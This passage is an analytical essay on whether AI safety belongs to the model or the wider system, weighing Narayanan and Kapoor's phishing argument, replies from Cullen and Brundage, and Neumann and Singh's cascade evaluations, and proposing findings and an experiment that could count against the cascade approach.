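### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and the replies

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against relying on models for safety in a 2024 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the harmful content. The model could therefore reliably refuse such requests only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous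 websites.

The title *AI safety is not a model property* overstates the paper's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They are writing mainly about misuse and expect their reasoning to apply less strongly to accidents or bias. They say explicitly that testing models is still useful. They want testers to stop asking whether a model can be misused, because it always can be, and instead to warn early of what attackers will soon be able to do.

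Model tests can also give defenders time to prepare. If a tester finds that a model can automate most of a cyberattack, banks can strengthen their defences before criminals get the same ability. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer that outsiders do this work, because a developer has little incentive to look for dangers it cannot fix.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied two months later that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it. He considers blanket statements for or against either level unhelpful. This seems right, but where to put safeguards is a separate question from where to test. For example, a model test can reveal a danger that only an email scanner can stop, and retraining the model may be the only fix for a problem found by testing the whole product.

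Brundage largely accepts the move from evaluating models to evaluating systems, though he warns that people can overstate it, and he extends evaluation to the company as well. For example, whether a burst of searches for software flaws is harmful depends on who is searching. The model may not have that information, but a company's security team might be able to find out. He adds that companies' safety policies change more slowly than their products, which gives outside evaluators with limited time something more stable to assess.

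One of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting judgements is out of date. They recommended measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do, and cited an analysis that rated the marginal risk of early 2024's open models for automated flaw-finding as low. Deutscher reports that by November 2026 frontier models had found thousands of flaws within a few months. The method of comparison is still valid, but evaluators can apply it only if they keep testing new models.

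This doesn't conflict much with Neumann and Singh, who want to add cascade evaluations to model tests. The practical disagreement is about where to spend money and staff time. If a model has open weights and dangerous abilities, additional resources should probably go to testing the model. The workplace mental health chatbot can harm an employee without any dangerous ability, so in that case they should go to testing the chain of technical and organisational components.

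### Could any finding count against cascades?

Neumann and Singh's definition raises a different worry. It counts the result as a cascade whether an error grows, shrinks or disappears, so it cannot be used to predict which will happen.

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the November outages were "cascading failures", a decades-old problem that had nothing to do with AI writing code. Others blame a chain of events that began with AI finding flaws. Both sides could correctly call the outages a cascade and still disagree about what happened and what to test next.

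The charge is a fair criticism of the definition, but definitions aren't true or false the way predictions are. Weather forecasts can be wrong even though "weather" covers both rain and sunshine. Neumann and Singh's claim that evaluators need to examine cascades can be tested if somebody states in advance what would count against it. Their research agenda includes testing systems in different configurations, but it doesn't specify a result that would change their minds.

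It can be quite simple to test whether an AI model contributed to a single incident. If the NSA's records showed that its staff were doing routine maintenance, or patching a flaw that a person had found without AI, there would be no basis for the supposed link between an AI model and that outage. The outage could still be called a cascade, but it would no longer be a reason to change how anyone evaluates flaw-finding models.

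For the general claim, three findings would be damaging:

- **Separate scores are enough.** Across many real applications, evaluators could predict the rate of serious failures from component tests alone.
- **Interactions rarely matter.** In a random sample of serious incidents, very few would have needed two or more components to combine. If none of 100 incidents did, the true share would probably be below about 3%.
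- **Looking inside doesn't help.** Teams that examined the chain would find no more dangerous failures, and repair them no faster, than teams that spent the same effort on end-to-end tests.

Researchers could test directly whether seeing a system's components and logs helps testers find dangerous combinations. They could hide one such combination in each of 20 applications out of 40, then give one group of testers only the finished products and another group the products, a list of components and the logs. The extra access would hardly be worth providing if the first group found 15 of the combinations and the second found 16, but the case for examining cascades would be much stronger if the first group found only 5 and the second found 15.

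The hidden combinations would have to resemble real ones, or the experiment would favour whichever group the researchers had in mind when designing them. To reduce this problem, the researchers could also follow the applications for six months after launch and count the serious failures each group had missed.
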